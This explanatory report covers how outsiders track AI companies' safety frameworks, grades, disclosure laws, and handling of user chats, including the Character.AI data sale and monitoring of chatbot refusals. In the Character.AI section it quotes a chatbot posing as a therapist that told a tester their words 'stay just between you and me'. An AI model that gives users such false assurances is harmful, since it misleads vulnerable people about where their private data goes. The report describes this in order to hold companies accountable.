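Karnofsky's argument should be taken seriously, because a rule does little good if it biases the measurement that triggers it. OpenAI had a similar incentive not to find long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But the argument applies to any safety rule that is burdensome for a company, and it could also support keeping the rule and having someone outside the company do the measurement.

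A stated standard makes such disagreements explicit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. All of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. The same method can compare two versions of one policy:

**change in score = w₁ × (new₁ − old₁) + … + wₙ × (newₙ − oldₙ)**

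Each *w* is the weight of a criterion, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a new version drops from 80 to 20 on binding limits but rises from 30 to 70 on public reporting. With equal weights, its total falls by 10 points. If reporting counts twice as much as limits, the total rises by about 7. Two graders can agree on every detail of the text and still disagree about whether the policy improved, but readers can see why from their weights.

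The industry's direction is clearer when judged only by commitments to halt development. In December 2025, METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for doing so. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that four of those eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause unilaterally. Anyone who values such commitments can call this a decline, whatever else the new versions added.

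The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex will create another classification problem. If OpenAI adds a condition about autonomy to its safeguards column, it will presumably call the edit a clarification, while its critics will call it a loosening. Comparing the two texts won't settle this, because they disagree about what the old text meant. A tracker could record both labels and the reading of the old text that each assumes.

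### Grades for safety and for disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than written policies. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts read evidence that the institute collected up to 3 June and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

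| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

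"Existential safety" here means preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ (2.3 or above) by 0.02 points and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but the table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give it a C. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition. Since then the institute has added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the lower grade doesn't establish that OpenAI's conduct got worse.

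The reviewers also had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so they could emphasize what they thought mattered most. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The criteria of Stelling and colleagues are more rigid and easier to audit.

The institute aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its choice of indicators reflects this. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. Someone who opposes the ban wouldn't consider endorsing it a safety practice. The institute also gives companies credit for completing its own survey, which five of the nine did. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of them founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel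 publicly rejected OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Rewarding disclosure raises the scores somewhat. When the published letter grades are converted to points, leaving out the information-sharing domain lowers every company's average by 0.05 to 0.15 points but doesn't change the order of the top four. The indirect effect is probably larger, because most of the evidence in the other five domains is also material that companies chose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor safety from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

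Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this confusion by grading only disclosure. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which produces the index, publishes a report on each company. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives OpenAI a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can block it, regardless of whether the practice is good. The fall in the index's average score that Gringras and Salahshoor cite is therefore a reason to worry about secrecy, but it isn't evidence that models became more dangerous.

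Awarding points for disclosure gives companies a reason to publish, which helps every other tracker, but it can also reward a company for describing weak protections at length. A company that publishes a bad test result may gain a point for openness and lose more than that for the result itself. Giving separate grades for disclosure and safety, as the Future of Life Institute partly does, at least lets readers see both effects.

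AI Lab Watch, which rated companies' efforts to prevent catastrophic risks, shows how fragile this work can be. Zach Stein-Perlman built it alone. As of July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, and updates to his other tracker, AI Safety Claims, had stopped two weeks earlier. Both appear to be dormant. The institute still used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research but had to add later work itself. It also used SaferAI's evidence and chose companies partly by their position on Arena's leaderboard, so report cards on conduct depend on other trackers much as forecasts do.

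### What the law makes companies publish

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for companies under SB 53: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also comply with their frameworks, and the law prohibits misleading statements about compliance. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which gives trackers some of the information they would otherwise have to collect themselves.

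In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, but the public may not see the full definitions.

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The framework and a report on each new frontier model | Risk assessments and incident reports sent to the state |
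| EU code of practice | A summary of the company's safety and security framework | The full framework |

Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has a separate document for these rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI names it as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU. The document's cybersecurity tiers closely follow the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, but the table that defines them lists no safeguards. OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". A tracker can quote these passages but would struggle to prove that OpenAI had violated them.

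OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. That may well describe its practices, but the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the framework being legally binding. A similar complaint today would face the objection that OpenAI has named a different document.

Even with these laws, outsiders can't confirm that a company ran the tests it describes, tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, or kept its safeguards on when staff used the model internally. They also don't know what the state has learned from the confidential reports. According to Gallagher, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the publication requirements may not last, since the White House recommended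 in March 2026 that federal law override state AI laws.

Independent audits would help establish whether companies follow their own rules, but they wouldn't strengthen weak rules. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework requires so little. She suggests borrowing from financial accounting, where a body outside the audited companies writes the standards and a government regulator oversees that body. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. An outside body could start with a more modest standard, requiring each company to name at least one test, the score that would stop a release, the models the test covers and an outsider to run it. xAI had already named a test and a score that would stop a release.

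## Tracking how AI companies handle user data

Privacy policies are public, like safety policies, and trackers can compare their versions in much the same way. But even a complete record of a policy covers only part of what can happen to a chat. It helps to separate four layers of data handling:

| Layer | Question | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | What may the company do with chats? | Everything, if they find all the documents |
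| Default setting | What happens if the user changes nothing? | Most of it, by opening an account |
| Storage and training | What does the company actually keep and use? | Almost nothing |
| Later demands | What can a court or a buyer obtain? | Court filings, usually after a dispute has begun |

The third layer probably matters most to users, and a company can often change it without touching the first two.

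### Anthropic starts training on chats by default

Anthropic used to train its models on consumers' chats only if the users had explicitly agreed. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would train on these chats unless users opted out. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applied the change to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions on those accounts. Business, government and education customers were exempt, as were developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API.

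Anthropic also extended the time it keeps chats from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. The 30-day period still applies to users who opt out. The new terms cover only new chats and old ones that the user resumes. Anthropic won't use a deleted chat for future training, but a user can't withdraw data from a model already trained on it.

The company said the chats would help it detect scams and abuse with fewer false alarms and improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning. Both reasons are plausible, but they would justify asking for volunteers just as well. Training on chats by default brings in far more data because most people leave settings alone.

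Anthropic did at least require existing users to make a choice if they wanted to keep using Claude after the deadline, but the design of that choice favored Anthropic. *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a guide from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), describes a prominent "Accept" button above a smaller training switch that was already on.

Opting out also has exceptions. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) notes that Anthropic may still process chats that its systems flag for safety review or that users report. Anthropic keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years.

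Even the deadline is hard to establish from Anthropic's page alone. The page, still dated 28 August, gives 8 October. But *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which the law firm Goldfarb sent to clients in mid-September, gave users until 28 September, and ICAI gave the same date. Anthropic presumably extended the deadline and edited its announcement, but the current page doesn't mention a change.

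An outsider can therefore reconstruct the terms and the default setting in detail, but can't confirm that Anthropic honors every opt-out or that its tools for filtering sensitive data work. The change also affects the fourth layer, because a court or a future owner could obtain a chat for about 60 times as long.

### A study of six companies' policies

With Anthropic's change, all six of the large American developers that Stanford researchers studied appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy in May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened accounts with each chatbot to find documents that appeared only during sign-up or in the settings.

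The researchers then labeled the passages by subject, such as retention, training or children's data. They based the labels mainly on California's consumer privacy law and added some for practices specific to AI. A second team member reviewed each person's work. They did not use language models for this because they worried about mistakes.

| | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
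|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a clear opt-out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training. The researchers included Amazon in their headline finding because its Nova chatbot showed users a notice that the company may review and keep their interactions to improve its services, including AI models.

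Some of the findings conflict. King and colleagues credit Google with a clear opt-out in their table but write elsewhere that it gives no clear way to opt out. In their text, they list Amazon, Google and OpenAI as companies that may train on uploaded files, but in a second table they list Google and Meta. A footnote describes Anthropic's change backwards, as a move from opt-out to opt-in. Some of these may be editing mistakes. But if specialists who check each other's work have trouble keeping track of the policies, ordinary users are unlikely to manage it.

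The researchers concluded that four of the six companies appear to include children's chats in training, but for three of them this was an inference. Google's policy allowed it for teenagers who opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred it from the companies' silence and their acceptance of teenage users, although the table lists Amazon as not accepting them. Microsoft ruled out training on the chats of signed-in users under 18. Anthropic barred users under 18 but didn't verify ages.

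A larger problem is that the policies use the word "may" throughout. When a company says it may train on chats, King and colleagues assume that it does, unless it rules this out. That is a sensible guess, given how much developers want new data. But "may" only gives a company permission, so the study is much better evidence of the six companies' policies than of their actual practices.

King and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Apart from Anthropic's change, they recorded the policies only at a single moment. They left out some secondary policies and all model cards, which are similar to system cards. They also excluded smaller companies, including Character.AI, whose policy was later disputed in court.

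### How Open Terms Archive records changes

Open Terms Archive, a free and open-source project, makes the kind of continuous record that a one-time study can't. It works in four steps:

1. A contributor enters the web address of a document and marks which part of the page holds the text.
2. Software downloads the page several times a day and removes menus, advertisements and other irrelevant material.
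3. If the text has changed, the software saves a new version with the date and time.
4. People read the changes and write short memos about the important ones, while the full set of versions stays open for anyone to download.

The project needs no permission from the companies. Wheeler's memo on Claude, dated the day after Anthropic's announcement, preserves details that Anthropic could later remove from its own page.

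The archive depends on people to maintain it. One of its collections covered 48 generative AI services and 141 documents. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, started it in 2023, and volunteers took over when the clinic's research project ended. Open Terms Archive stopped updating that collection on 1 December 2025. It had started a newer one three weeks earlier, which covers 12 services and 56 documents. Changes to page addresses and layouts can also prevent the archive from downloading documents, and it asks volunteers to help repair them.

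A service's terms are often scattered across several documents, so a tracker that misses one can miss a relevant term. The newer collection has almost five documents per service, and King and colleagues needed six to describe OpenAI's practices. For Google's Gemini, a list by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin includes general terms, a policy on prohibited uses and additional terms for particular services. Companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary ones.

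Terms also vary by region, so a tracker needs a separate history for each region to follow one company properly. Open Terms Archive's newer collection follows the English terms for the European Union from a server in Bremen, so it could miss a change that applies only to Americans. ConductAtlas' *Provision Registry* lists an OpenAI privacy policy labeled "ROW", presumably for "rest of world".

Settings inside an app are harder still to archive. Software that downloads public web pages won't capture Anthropic's pop-up or the notice in Amazon's chatbot. Someone would have to keep test accounts on each plan and in each country, and regularly take screenshots of the settings. Companies can also show different designs to different users, so even regular screenshots might miss some versions.

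Comparing archived versions of a policy can't reveal a change in practice when the policy's verbs are vague. If the policy already permits training on chats, the company can start or stop doing so without editing the text, and the archive will show no change.

More frequent tracking doesn't solve this, and it produces many unimportant alerts. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms. In autumn 2026 it gave the same "medium" rating to a new date on the privacy policy of Cursor, a coding tool, and a restructuring of Anthropic's usage policy. A usage policy sets rules for customers' behavior, so even a thorough rewrite may not change how Anthropic handles their chats.

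ConductAtlas gave a "high" rating to xAI's new terms of service, which replaced the name "xAI" with "SpaceXSI". The change could be simple rebranding, or a different legal entity could now be responsible for users' data. Comparing the old and new terms should show which entity is party to the contract, but not whether anyone's default settings changed, whether chats moved to new systems or who inside the larger business can now read them.

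### A court order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI had told users that it would remove deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep output data it would otherwise have deleted, as part of The New York Times's copyright infringement lawsuit against it. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

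According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers. The court excluded the Enterprise plan, and OpenAI said that education customers were also unaffected. The order didn't affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement either, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers and so has nothing to preserve.

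OpenAI called the order an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments, but its deletion policy had an exception for data it was legally required to keep. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that district judge Sidney Stein rejected the company's objections and suggested that its user agreement allowed the data to be kept.

OpenAI therefore followed the wording of its terms while doing the opposite of what most users expected. Someone who deleted a chat on 1 June would have expected it to be gone by 1 July, but OpenAI still had it. The policy didn't need a new clause, so a tracker that compared versions of the policy would have had nothing to report. Outsiders learned about the change from the court case and OpenAI's own announcement.

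OpenAI's obligation to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under a deal that became public on 9 October. The deal did not release the chats OpenAI had already preserved, and in late October the company said it was still storing some data from April to September, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to OpenAI, only a small, audited legal and security team could access the data. OpenAI also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on.

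The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the Times about 20 million anonymized chat logs, and that OpenAI immediately appealed. Removing names protects users only partly, because people often describe their families, jobs and illnesses in enough detail for a reader to identify them.

### Character.AI's chats go up for sale

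Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, including some that present themselves as therapists or doctors. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, including data from more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Joshua Hong, 2026) reports that the sale covered private conversations, internet addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

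Character.AI's privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." A coalition of 42 attorneys general argued that the sale would break this promise (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Character.AI replied that the same policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Privacy policies often promise not to sell data but permit its transfer along with the business, and users may find the difference hard to see.

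A tracker of written terms would miss some of what users were told, because it appeared in no policy. In a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist produced the message "anything you share here stays just between you and me". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the quotation from a court filing by the states.

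The first contract with a buyer contained few protections. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed three days before it signed, agreed on 16 November to pay $10 million and take on some liabilities. The contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's statements in the contract about user consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy commitments for after the sale.

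At the states' urging, the court ordered that a consumer privacy ombudsman review any proposed sale, and the Justice Department's bankruptcy trustee chose the data privacy expert Lucy Thompson for the role (Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*). Character.AI had asked to keep the buyer's financial backer confidential but then identified it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The terms had improved by the end of the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Adults' chats will move to the new owner so that adults can keep using their accounts, but the accounts of users under 18 and the associated data will not be transferred. The company also described the buyer as committed to its existing privacy standards, though a statement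 in a press release is much weaker than a duty written into the court's order. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Excluding the accounts of current minors does not protect chats that adult users wrote before they turned 18. A user who was 16 in 2024 and is 18 now may have years of these chats in their account. The states asked the court for broader protection that would cover chats users wrote as minors. Minors who gave a false age when they signed up could also be left unprotected.

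The sale also includes Character.AI's models. If the company trained them on minors' conversations, excluding the original chats from the sale won't remove what the models learned from them. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data. Answering those questions would require evidence from the third layer, which neither the privacy policy nor the sale contract can provide.

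### Finding changes that nobody announced

Outsiders can sometimes detect changes in a company's practice by testing its product repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that tracks which subjects chatbots refuse to discuss.

AI Watchman covers 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center's research subjects and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. It uses 3,121 passages in English and Chinese from Wikipedia pages on these topics. It biweekly prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the passages, and records any refusals. Because the request stays the same, a lasting change in the refusal rate suggests that something has changed at the company.

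Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on nearly every subject, as OpenAI had said it would. The tests also showed changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel, and in early September, GPT-5 began refusing some passages about abortion medication.

Dai and colleagues suggest the war in Gaza and a bill in Texas as possible explanations for these changes. The test can't show whether a company changed a rule on purpose, retrained a filter for some other reason or caused the refusals by accident. The average category also has only about 60 passages, so a single extra refusal raises its rate by nearly two percentage points. A change that persists over several rounds is much more convincing than a one-time jump.

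AI Watchman can track refusals because they are visible in a chatbot's answers, but data handling usually leaves no such trace. ChatGPT's answers looked the same whether or not OpenAI was keeping deleted chats. Training does affect a model, but one conversation is a tiny part of the data, and the effect may appear only in a model released months later. If that model outputs something a user once mentioned, the information could have come from a website or another person's chat. Asking the chatbot whether it was trained on a conversation doesn't help, because it has no reliable record of its training data.

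### Ways to verify what companies store and use

Language models sometimes memorize parts of their training data and repeat them word for word. This makes a limited test possible. A researcher could open an account, turn training off and type in a sentence containing a random code that exists nowhere else. When the company releases its next model, the researcher compares how likely the model finds that code with how likely it finds other codes, generated in the same way but never typed in. If the company didn't train on the chat, then:

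**chance that the planted code ranks first = 1 ÷ (number of comparison codes + 1)**

With 99 comparison codes, the planted code would rank first by chance 1% of the time, so one such result would be weak evidence. A researcher could repeat the test with 20 accounts. If the company had not trained on the chats, three or more planted codes would rank first in only about 1 in 1,000 such experiments, so that result would strongly suggest that the company had trained on chats from users who had opted out.

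A negative result would prove much less, because the company might have removed the codes with a privacy filter, used only a sample of chats, or trained on the sentences without the model memorizing them. The test also requires the model's probabilities for particular words, which companies don't always provide. It can show only that the planted chats were used in training, so other users still wouldn't know whether theirs were.

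An auditor with access to the training data could check directly. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 random chats from users who opted out and finds none of them in the data. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true rate, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the sample size:

**3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%**

That would be reassuring but not conclusive, since 0.1% of ten million chats is still 10,000. The search would also have to recognize chats that the company had shortened, rewritten or stripped of names. Most importantly, the auditor would need to know that the company had handed over every dataset. METR's work at Anthropic depended on access in the same way. An auditor of user data would also need protection against redactions that hide the main findings.

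Regulators can demand records that a company would not volunteer. The US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against three companies that used personal information to train AI systems, including the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, and made them delete both the data and the algorithms. By the time of the Stanford study, it had taken no such action over privacy against a large developer of language models. California residents can ask a company what personal information it has collected about them and tell it to delete that information, but they still rely on the company's own answer. A separate California law on training data, in force since 2026, requires only high-level summaries.

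Employees and contractors have revealed practices that no policy describes in detail. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider that they routinely saw information identifying users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material. Such accounts are valuable because they come from people who have seen what companies actually do with data. But they may not be representative, since each worker sees only a small part of the system, and a company can deny or reinterpret what they report.

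Some services require less trust from their users. King and colleagues mention Tinfoil, which runs models inside secure hardware so that customers can verify its privacy protections. People can also run an open-weight model on their own computer, so that no AI company receives the chat. However, the model is usually less capable, and the user becomes responsible for keeping the conversations safe.
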